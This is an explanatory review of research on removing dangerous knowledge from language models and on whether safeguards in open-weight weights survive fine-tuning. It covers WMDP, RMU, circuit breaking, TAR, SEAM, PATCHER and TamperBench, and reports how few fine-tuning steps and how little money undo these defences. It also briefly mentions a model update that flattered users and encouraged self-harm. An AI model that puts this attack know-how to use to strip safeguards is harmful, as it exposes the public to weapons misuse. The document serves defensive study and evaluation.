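Such a delay can still be valuable if people use it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) predicts that capabilities initially limited to a few rich developers will spread gradually to actors with less computing power as chips and algorithms improve. It suggests that controls on computing may therefore delay a capability rather than prevent it, and that society would have to use the time to prepare. The same reasoning applies to a safeguard in the weights. A few months might be enough to fix software flaws that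 the model could find, but not to build a country's defences against a new pathogen.

### Other differences between software and metal

Tampering with a model produces none of the visible signs that the consultants counted on. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, warns that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models quickly and cheaply. The computers they use look like any others. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can detect from some distance, and that AI has no obvious counterpart. Outsiders may notice when somebody posts an altered model on a public site, but by then others may have copies.

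Whether anyone can detect the removal of a safeguard depends partly on how much computing it takes. If removal took nearly as much as the original training, an attacker would need a large data centre, which a government might be able to monitor. A government would have nothing to detect if a few hours of fine-tuning were enough.

A developer also cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, OpenAI could have withdrawn only its own copy. The Authority was supposed to keep redrawing its line between safe and dangerous,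 but a developer that releases open weights can redraw the line only for its next model.

The developer removes information from a model, but the same information may survive in textbooks, scientific papers or another model. A user might then supply it in a request or in fine-tuning data, whereas information alone cannot restore denatured uranium. How much this weakens an AI safeguard depends on whether the missing capability consists of a few facts or a skill that the model would have to learn from many examples.

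AI developers have an advantage over anyone trying to denature plutonium, because they can choose what a model learns from and, if one method fails, try another on the next model. The amounts of heat and neutrons that plutonium-240 gives off are fixed, and they turned out to be too small to keep plutonium out of bombs. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first, long stage of training, so choices made then could affect much of what a model knows. But this control is imprecise, and they list as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from training data that a filter has passed as harmless.

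Checking an AI safeguard is in some ways easier than checking nuclear fuel and in others harder. The best evidence about HALEU and reactor-grade plutonium is secret, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust, whereas anyone can attack a published model and report what happened. Rosati and colleagues recommend testing a defence across a wide range of fine-tuning settings, with as much harmful data as possible, and with attacks designed by people who know how the defence works. But measuring uranium gives a definite answer, while a hundred failed attacks on a model do not rule out that the next one will succeed. A published model also cannot be recalled, so a distrustful checker would need access before release. That may be hard to arrange between governments, and Baker warns that inspectors might have to detect some violations with only limited access to source code, hardware or models.

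### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Some writers compare AI directly to nuclear material. Irma Arguello, in a paper for the security organisation NPSGlobal, calls model weights the "fissile core" of AI and argues that developers should protect them rather than give them away. Sastry and colleagues compare training with uranium enrichment. In their analogy, chips correspond to centrifuges, data centres to enrichment plants, and models above or below some level of capability to high- or low-enriched uranium. They find this encouraging because governments have more or less managed the risks of enrichment for decades.

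Sastry and colleagues also note a limit to the nuclear comparison, which is that it has no obvious parallel to the release of model weights. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough for a country to build one, because the country also needs the material. Published weights, however, let a person with moderate expertise skip the enormous computation that produced the model. This is a problem for Arguello's image, because in her account weights are as dangerous as fissile material, yet they spread as easily as a document.

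Others doubt that nuclear technology is the right comparison. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) finds biological research a better parallel, because uranium and plutonium are rare and closely monitored, and misusing them takes a government's effort, whereas individual researchers can work with language models. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) accepts the nuclear comparison for AI's possible consequences but rejects it for the physics. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being an advantage. If so, governments would have a lasting reason to restore any capability a developer had removed.

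Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She reports the critics' main objections: nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the work, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly. She replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance, because it can provide concepts, make ambitious proposals thinkable, and show which nuclear policies would fail for AI and why.

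Her defence works well for denaturing, where the differences show what a safeguard would have to overcome. Of the objections she lists, the breadth of AI's uses causes the most trouble for the first two tests. Sastry and colleagues note that one can infer a narrower range of uses from enriched uranium than from a highly capable model. Regulators could therefore set a single limit for uranium, at 20 per cent enrichment, and argue only about whether it was the right one. A model that helps with chemistry, programming and persuasion would need a separate limit for each, and in some of these fields the dangerous skill may be the same as the useful one.

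## Can dangerous knowledge be removed from a model after training?

A model may fail to give a dangerous answer because its developer trained it to refuse or because it lacks the knowledge. The two cases look alike until somebody finds a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets past the refusal. A model that has only learned to refuse can then give the full answer, but one without the knowledge can at best guess.

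Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. If it worked, it would resemble diluting highly enriched uranium with uranium-238, because the developer would change the model itself and could then give it to anyone.

### The WMDP test

Researchers first needed a way to measure dangerous knowledge, and companies kept their own tests private. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published a test in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). The conference version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses will score about 25 per cent.

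Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions after working out how a model might help with each stage of an attack. The biology questions cover topics such as the history of biological weapons and laboratory methods for reconstructing viruses. The cybersecurity questions cover the stages of an attack, from scouting the target to keeping control of a computer after breaking in.

The test is a proxy because a public list of dangerous questions would itself help attackers. It covers knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as an earlier step, a neighbouring topic or one component of a larger task, and excludes every question that an expert flagged as sensitive. In private testing, two models scored about the same on 122 of the excluded biology questions as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is some evidence that the public questions are a fair substitute.

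WMDP measures knowledge, not the ability to use it. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks what a weapon maker would need. A model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

### Representation misdirection

Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on the model's internal state. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next for every token (a word or part of a word). RMU makes these numbers useless on dangerous subjects and tries to leave them unchanged on everything else.

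The researchers collected two bodies of text. The "forget" text consisted of biology papers and of documents about hacking from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The "retain" text came from Wikipedia. They also picked a random direction, u, in the space of possible internal states and kept it fixed. Let h(t) be the internal state at one chosen layer when the original model reads token t, and h′(t) the state in the copy under training. Training adjusts the copy's weights to make this total as small as possible:

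loss = average of ‖h′(t) − c·u‖² over the forget text + α × average of ‖h′(t) − h(t)‖² over the retain text

The double bars stand for distance, c is a large number, and α sets how much the retain text counts. On forget text, the loss falls as the internal state moves towards the same strong, meaningless signal for every token, which the later layers cannot easily process. On retain text, the loss stays low as long as the state remains close to the original model's. The researchers needed to adjust the weights of only three layers.

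The original scores looked very good. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, measures general knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

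Accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell to within ten points of chance, while accuracy on general knowledge fell by at most two points. Three older methods removed less of the hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B and lowered its MMLU score by about 7 to 17 points.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the unlearned models still held knowledge that didn't appear in their answers. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the models' internal states, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automatic search for jailbreaks. The search broke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps it still got only gibberish from a copy treated with an early version of the method.

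However, they did not offer RMU as a protection against fine-tuning. They reasoned that a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning just before it deploys a model, and they left the problem of retraining open-weight models to future work.

### Circuit breaking

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, built on RMU but had a different aim. They wanted to interrupt a harmful answer while the model was producing it, much as a circuit breaker cuts off a current. They trained on examples of harmful answers, together with harmless text for the model to retain:

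loss = a × max(0, cos(h′, h)) on harmful text + b × ‖h′ − h‖ on retain text

The cosine is 1 when the new and original internal states point in the same direction, and 0 when they are at right angles. On harmful text, training turns the new state away from the original one and stops once the two are at right angles. Because the method needs no random target, it avoids the careful tuning of c that RMU requires.

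Zou and colleagues tested circuit breaking on Llama 3 8B, a model that already refused many harmful requests. Before the treatment, the model gave harmful answers an average of 38.1 per cent of the time across plain requests and nine kinds of attack. Circuit breaking cut this to 3.8 per cent, while the model's average score on a set of general tests fell only from 68.8 to 68.3.

None of the nine attacks changed the weights, so the result provides little evidence about the safety of an open-weight release. Casper and colleagues describe a later experiment in which circuit breaking also stopped a model from using a document in the request to answer dangerous questions. Removing the model's knowledge would not be enough to prevent that, since the model can read the answer in the document. But tampering defeated this protection too.

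### Whether the knowledge was erased or hidden

An experiment before RMU had already given reason for doubt. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied models small enough for them to follow what fine-tuning changed. One model could count how often a certain letter occurred in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In the training strings the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could get every answer right by counting the old letter and adding the difference.

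Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually left the old capability intact and added a thin "wrapper" of this kind on top. Removing a few weights, or training for a few more steps, brought the old capability back. They saw similar behaviour in models trained on simple short stories.

If unlearning also adds only a wrapper, a little further training should restore the WMDP scores, even if the training text contains none of the missing facts. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this on Zephyr-7B in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They compared RMU with NPO, a general-purpose unlearning method, and with refusal training on the same dangerous subjects. They counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal could not hide the knowledge. Then they fine-tuned each protected model on ten examples that did not overlap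 with the knowledge being tested. The unprotected model had scored 64.4 per cent on the biology questions.

| Protection | Score with protection | Score after ten unrelated examples | Share of the drop undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

Ten examples that don't mention pathogens cannot teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions about them, so most of the knowledge must have stayed in the weights. With a thousand unrelated examples, all three models recovered completely. Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model to its original score without changing any weights, by altering its internal state as it ran.

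By this measure, RMU was less durable than the refusal training it was supposed to improve on. Its one advantage was that it hid knowledge better from tools that read answers from the intermediate layers. These tools scored 31.8 per cent on the RMU model and 48.2 per cent on the model with refusal training. That probably explains why Li and colleagues' classifiers found so little. The classifiers examined the model's internal state, which RMU had disrupted, but the information was still in the weights.

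If a model can recall unlearned facts after further training, that training may have taught it some of them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to rule this out. They used facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the exact years of twentieth-century events. After unlearning a whole set, they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Any improvement on the 157 therefore had to come from information still in the weights.

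Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Their tests also used general examination questions and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. When unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on useful material by no more than 5 per cent, retraining restored at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy on facts left out of the retraining. This figure somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. A model that originally scored 60 per cent on four-option questions could lose every fact and still score 25 per cent by guessing, which is about 42 per cent of its original accuracy. Even allowing for guesses, 88 per cent means that most of the information had survived.

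The same experiments cast doubt on a common test of unlearning, in which researchers fine-tune a model on invented facts and then try to remove them. Deeb and Roger found that such tests may make an unlearning method look more durable than it is. Dangerous knowledge usually comes from the original training, and knowledge learned then appears to be harder to remove.

Newer work has not overturned these findings. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning had consistently undone the leading methods. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), fine-tuning for a harmless, unrelated purpose can undo unlearning by accident. This is a serious weakness in open-weight models, because people download them to adapt them. Unlike re-enriching uranium, restoring a model's knowledge of pathogens might happen by mistake and go unnoticed,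 for example when a law firm fine-tunes the model on its contracts.

Researchers still often report progress as they did in 2024, using benchmark scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, presents a method that beats RMU on two models, with lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores. Those results are useful for a model kept on a company's server, but they don't show whether the removal would survive retraining, since models treated with RMU also scored well before anyone retrained them.

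Restoring Zephyr-7B's WMDP score took almost no effort. Anyone able to run an open-weight model can also fine-tune it on ten examples, and once one person publishes the restored model, others can use it without repeating the work. The recovered score does not prove that the model could help anyone build a weapon, and Zephyr-7B probably never could.

### What unlearning does to useful knowledge

RMU also removed knowledge it should have left alone. Li and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B kept its general biology and computer science but lost introductory virology and computer security. The MMLU average barely reflects this loss because it covers 57 subjects. Losing 30 points in each of two subjects would lower the average by only about one point, which is the drop that the table of original scores shows for Zephyr-7B.

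People who work near a danger need this knowledge most. Nurses and public health officials need some virology, and network defenders need to understand how attackers work. Li and colleagues accepted that unlearning could harm defenders as much as attackers, particularly in cybersecurity. They suggested that the developer might keep custody of the original model and let approved users reach it through its servers, while everyone else got the unlearned version. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

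Unlearning can have another side effect that ordinary exam scores don't show. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes unlearned models that answer harmless questions worse when the questions contain words from the forget text. A possible cause is that the RMU formula ties a meaningless signal to every token of the forget text, and many of those tokens are ordinary scientific vocabulary.

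### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Ordinary unlearning changes what a model does but barely changes most of its weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed how much this matters. They trained a small model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until their outputs were almost identical.

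The bilingual model now behaved as though it had never seen Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which they trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. So a model can produce exactly the same outputs as one that lacks a capability and still have most of that capability in its weights.

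Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an old one, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models. Lee and colleagues propose applying unlearning to the old model before distilling it. The new model then learns only from the old model's outputs, so it does not pick up knowledge that the old model still holds but no longer expresses. In their experiments with language and arithmetic, restoring the removed abilities through retraining was much harder in these distilled models than in models that had only undergone unlearning.

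Full distillation means training a model from the beginning, so the researchers also tested a version that needs less computing. They damaged the unlearned model's weights by shrinking them and adding random noise, then used distillation to restore its useful abilities. More damage gave more protection but took more computing to repair. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. The method also required people to label only 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas perfect filtering would mean checking all of it.

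The results on WMDP were weaker. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and found that their method slowed the recovery of both biology and cybersecurity knowledge. But the model's MMLU score was 4.88 per cent lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between protection and usefulness. The researchers suspect that they did not repair the model for long enough, because they could distil on only 0.015 per cent as much text as it was originally trained on. They may be right, but the impressive result still comes from very small models and from subjects that are easy to tell apart, such as Korean and English, which are easier to separate than dangerous and ordinary virology.

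A developer that already planned to distil a model could apply unlearning first at little extra cost. Doing this for its largest model would cost nearly as much as another training run. At best, the resulting model would be as hard to retrain on the dangerous material as one that had never seen it. That would be a real improvement over RMU, because an attacker would have to teach the model the subject rather than uncover knowledge it still had.

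### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Dangerous knowledge would be easier to remove if it were stored in known weights, and some researchers now train models to store it that way. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents selective gradient masking, which directs what the model learns from text labelled as dangerous into a reserved set of weights. The developer can remove those weights after training and leave the rest.

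The method has an advantage over filtering when the labels are incomplete, as they always are in a collection of text too large for people to read. A filter lets through any dangerous document it fails to recognise, and the whole model learns from it. Under selective gradient masking, unlabelled text on the dangerous subject still mainly changed the reserved weights, apparently because they already held the related knowledge. The researchers showed this tolerance of labelling errors in a controlled test that removed one of two languages from a model trained on short stories. They also compared the method with weaker and stricter filters for removing biology.

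*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects. Each dangerous subject gets its own module, so one training run yields versions of the model with any combination of those capabilities. Otherwise, a developer would have to train a separate model for each combination. In models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and far better when only part of the data was labeled.

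Another proposal from 2026, *Mark, Don't Erase*, leaves hazardous knowledge in the model. It describes training the model to give hazardous answers only when a special marker precedes its reply, and to refuse otherwise. The developer's server inserts the marker for approved users, and ordinary users cannot insert it themselves. This avoids the loss of useful knowledge, but anyone who had the weights could insert the marker too, so the method could protect a model only while the developer keeps the weights private.

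Separate modules could suit an open-weight release better, because the developer can delete a module before publishing the rest. They cannot help with a model that already exists, because the developer has to decide which subjects are dangerous before training begins. A developer that keeps a deleted module for approved users must also guard it, since it holds the capability in compact form. A thief who combined the module with the public weights would probably have the complete model.

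## Can safeguards in released weights survive retraining?

Methods such as RMU and circuit breaking make a model safer at release, but a little fine-tuning afterwards can undo them. To counter this, a developer can fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful material during training, check how dangerous the copy has become, and adjust the original weights so that the next copy fine-tuned this way will be safer.

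Researchers treat this as a game between a developer and an attacker. The developer publishes the weights, then the attacker, who has complete access to the model, fine-tunes it for as long as his budget allows. The developer wins if the model is still safe afterwards. The model must also remain useful, because otherwise a developer could win by replacing the weights with random numbers.

### TAR

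The best-known method of this kind is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed that the attacker would use far less computing power than the original training took, since anyone with more could train their own model without safeguards. They typically allowed the attacker 500 steps of fine-tuning, each of which adjusts the weights once.

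They applied the method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, in two nested loops:

1. Before the loops begin, the developer installs an ordinary safeguard. In this case it scrambled the model's internal state on hazardous text.
2. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it on hazardous text for 64 steps.
3. At several points along the attack, the developer measures how well the copy predicts hazardous text that it has not just trained on.
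4. In the outer loop, the developer uses these measurements to adjust the original weights, then discards the copy.
5. The developer repeats the inner attack and the outer adjustment 750 times, with attacks that use different data.

The outer loop adjusts the weights to make this total as small as possible:

loss = λ₁ × (average of T after the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × (R before any attack)

T measures how much the attacked copy has recovered. It is lowest when the copy gives every possible next token in a hazardous sentence the same probability, and so cannot predict how the sentence continues. R protects general ability. It adds the model's error in predicting harmless text to the squared distance between its new and old internal states on that text, much as RMU does. The two λs set how much T and R count.

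The choice of T mattered. Henderson and colleagues had rewarded their small model for making the attacker's error large. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a large language model, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell again, so a patient attacker would have succeeded. When they rewarded uncertainty instead, the attacker's error eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack. In the landscape picture of training, the model sits on a high plateau where no direction leads the attacker downhill.

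To calculate exactly how to adjust the original weights, the developer would have to trace how each one affects all 64 steps of the attack, which would take too much computing for a model of this size. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, works out which change would make the attacked copy safer, and applies that change to the original.

The researchers then attacked the finished model in up to 26 ways, for 500 steps by default. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%.

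| Subject | No safeguard | RMU after attack | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

The attacks removed almost all of RMU's effect, whereas TAR kept the scores close to chance. But TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points, several times the loss from RMU. The developer can choose a milder setting of λ₁, 1 instead of 4. The model in the biology test then scored 62.5 per cent on general knowledge, but its average biology score after an attack rose to 39.9.

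These scores are averages over all the attacks, and an attacker needs only one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was less reliable against some forms of fine-tuning that need less computing power and against some training speeds unlike those in its simulated attacks. One kind of attack raised the biology score to 58.7 when TAR's training had not included it, but only to 29.7 when the inner loop included a short version. They took this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses. It also suggests that the protection depends heavily on which attacks the developer thinks of, and nobody can patch copies that people have already downloaded.

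TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals than at blocking hazardous knowledge. After tampering, a model with TAR gave harmful answers to 63.9 per cent of the test requests, compared with 72.5 per cent for a model with ordinary refusal training. The TAR model also scored lower on a test of conversation, at 6.3 compared with 8.1.

### What outside testing found

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined several such defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They warned that even testing a defence is very difficult, and tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

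Their work led to two corrections in the TAR paper. First, the supposedly harmless text that Tamirisa and colleagues had used to preserve general ability contained a good deal of hazardous material, so some requests could still draw out hazardous knowledge without any fine-tuning. Tamirisa's team fixed this weakness by cleaning the data and retraining the models.

The second fault was in standard software that shuffles training examples. It did not apply the researchers' settings, so the test attacks presented their examples in orders already used to train the model. Tamirisa and colleagues now report that, after they fixed this, the safeguard still held reliably for 500 steps, but the result at 1,000 steps varied from run to run. Past 500 steps, the outcome could therefore depend merely on the order of the attacker's examples.

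### SEAM

When TAR withstood an attack, the attacked model usually lost general ability too. Tamirisa and colleagues regarded this loss as a problem for the attacker. SEAM, a safeguard from 2025, is designed to cause such damage, so that anyone who trains the model for harm ends up with a model that is bad at everything.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) describe how SEAM does this in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. At any point in training, one can calculate the direction in which the weights should move to reduce the model's error on a given task. Let g(harm) be that direction for harmful answers and g(useful) the direction for ordinary ones. SEAM adds this term to the developer's training loss:

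cos(g(harm), g(useful))

Training minimizes this cosine. If it reaches −1, the two directions are opposite, and every step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at ordinary ones. A further term pushes the model away from harmful answers before anyone attacks it. Training on safe refusals is meant to keep the model useful, and was more stable in SEAM's experiments than training on ordinary text.

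The idea has no close nuclear counterpart, and it is weaker than it sounds because models can be copied. A government that ruined its only stock of reactor fuel while trying to purify it would have lost the fuel, but someone who ruins a model while retraining it can open another copy of the file and try different settings. He loses only the computing time, and he learns which settings to avoid.

Honest users may find the damage harder to deal with because they won't expect it. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that people who fine-tune a TAR model must keep hazardous text out of their data, or the model may perform badly. A model with TAR could still learn harmless subjects. After fine-tuning on economics texts, its economics score rose from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent, while its hazardous biology score rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 per cent. A hospital or vaccine laboratory would find it much harder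 to keep hazardous biology out of its data.

Kuo and colleagues also found that some of these defences can be bypassed with techniques that need little compute and no retraining. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance.

### TamperBench

Each team had been testing its own defence with its own attacks and measures, so nobody could compare the results. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences.

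Two of the nine kinds use only harmless data and imitate a user who weakens the safeguards by accident. Six fine-tune the model on harmful data in different ways. The last interferes with the model's internal state without changing its weights.

The researchers scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. They scored usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU general knowledge exam. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth.

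This limit on lost usefulness keeps the benchmark from exaggerating the danger. Without it, full fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B look very harmful, but the model's exam score had fallen from 59 to 18 per cent. Such a model may agree to any request but lack the ability to carry out most of them.

All 21 models failed, with the worst attack on each producing a harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. A variant of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak, did the most damage to 14 of the models and averaged 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful data was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it trained a small set of added ones. The other three harmful kinds of tampering averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, though less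 so.

The defended models did little better than the original. The table compares the two that showed some improvement. CRL is an extension of circuit breaking.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmfulness after the worst attack | MMLU-Pro score before any attack |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | about 0.45 |
| CRL | 0.87 | about 0.45 |
| TAR | about 0.76 | about 0.18 |

TAR was the more resistant of the two, but it had lost more than half its exam score before anyone attacked it. About 8 of the 27 lost points came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. CRL showed a benefit only when the fine-tuning data were harmless, with an average harmfulness of 0.26 instead of 0.35.

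Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. TAR lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two defences cut the Llama models' exam scores below 0.1 but still left harmfulness at 0.70 or more.

Some defences worked against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data in which only 2 per cent of the examples were harmful. Against this attack, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The same tuned defences failed against the full-strength attack, where every score was 0.82 or higher. This suggests that a defence might stop users from removing a safeguard by accident, even if it cannot stop a determined attacker.

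TamperBench measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests, while WMDP measures whether it has hazardous knowledge, so TamperBench's results do not directly contradict TAR's scores on WMDP. But they do show that TAR is not a general defense against tampering. Using a larger model is also unlikely to help. In preliminary tests, the same simple fine-tuning attack brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion weights.

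### PATCHER

TAR trained against simulated attacks of 64 steps, and real ones can be much longer. Simulating longer attacks takes a lot of computation because TAR runs a new attack each time it adjusts the original weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which simulates longer attacks but reuses each one many times.

PATCHER first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps. It then subtracts the original weights from the attacked ones. The difference, δ, is a list of numbers that records how far the attack moved each weight. During the next 1,000 steps of defence, PATCHER can imitate the attack simply by adding δ to the current weights. It trains the model to give safe answers in both conditions:

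loss = α × (error on safe answers with δ added) + (1 − α) × (error on safe answers without δ)

The researchers set α at 0.5 and repeated the cycle 15 times, for a total of 15 × 300 = 4,500 simulated attack steps. Running a fresh 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would have taken 4.5 million attack steps.

The reused δ becomes slightly out of date as the weights change, so the researchers worked out how much harm this does. Let σ be the relative error in the direction in which the defence moves the weights. When the simulated attack is shorter than the real one, they show that

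σ ≤ η × [A × T(real) + B × (T(real) − T(simulated))] + smaller terms

T is the number of attack steps, η is the size of each step, and A and B depend on how sharply the training landscape curves. Closing the gap between the simulated and the real attack therefore directly lowers the upper limit on the error. Reusing δ for k steps adds a term proportional to η² × k, which is small if η is small and k is moderate. In practice, resistance improved quickly as the simulated attack grew from 50 to 300 steps, then levelled off.

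The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The attacker fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on a mixture of 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. The table shows how often the model then gave fully harmful answers to requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. The three columns differ only in the source of the attacker's harmful examples.

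| Defence | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER's training included practice attacks that used other examples from BeaverTails, so its 18.2 per cent measures its resistance to a very similar attack. With harmful examples from Toxic-DPO, its advantage over ordinary safety training shrank to less than five points, which is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of ordinary training. PATCHER did somewhat better on two other sets of requests after the same attack, so it was still of some use. But a real attacker can try several datasets and keep whichever works best. The 71.4 per cent is therefore a better guide to an open-weight release than the 18.2 per cent.

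TAR's result is not conclusive either. In this test it did far worse than ordinary safety training, but Hossain and colleagues found it slightly better than no added defence, and its developers had found it much better at keeping hazardous knowledge out of reach. These tests used different models, settings and measures. PATCHER's figures also come from its own developers, and outside testing could change them substantially, as it did TAR's.

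### Resistance as a price

Researchers who see steady progress reply that nobody should expect a safeguard to last for ever. A few dozen steps of fine-tuning undo the leading unlearning methods. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, the best defences withstand several hundred steps when outsiders test them, though their developers often report thousands or tens of thousands. Even several hundred steps is a large improvement in a few years.

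Tamirisa and colleagues also found that lengthening TAR's simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64 extended the period in which an attacker made no progress. A developer could therefore increase resistance by using more computing to simulate longer attacks.

On this view, it makes more sense to report how much effort an attacker needs to defeat a safeguard than to call the safeguard secure or broken. Henderson et al. and Rosati et al. had already defined resistance by the amount of computing or the number of training steps an attack requires. Qi et al. likewise recommend that researchers limit their claims to well-defined attackers. A useful claim might be that no attack with fewer than 500 steps, 1,000 examples and 40 attempts restored more than a quarter of the lost capability. Researchers should also report how much the safeguard reduced the model's general ability, because a developer can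 always increase resistance by making the model worse.

A rough calculation turns 500 steps into money. Suppose that each step covers 16,000 tokens, so the whole attack covers 8 million. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. For a model with 8 billion weights, that comes to

6 × 8 billion × 8 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ operations.

A chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in a little over an hour. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, 40 attempts would cost less than $100. The attacker also needs data, some skill and enough memory to train the model, so the true cost is higher. But even if this estimate is a hundred times too low, the cost is under $10,000, and only the first attacker has to pay it, since others can copy the result.

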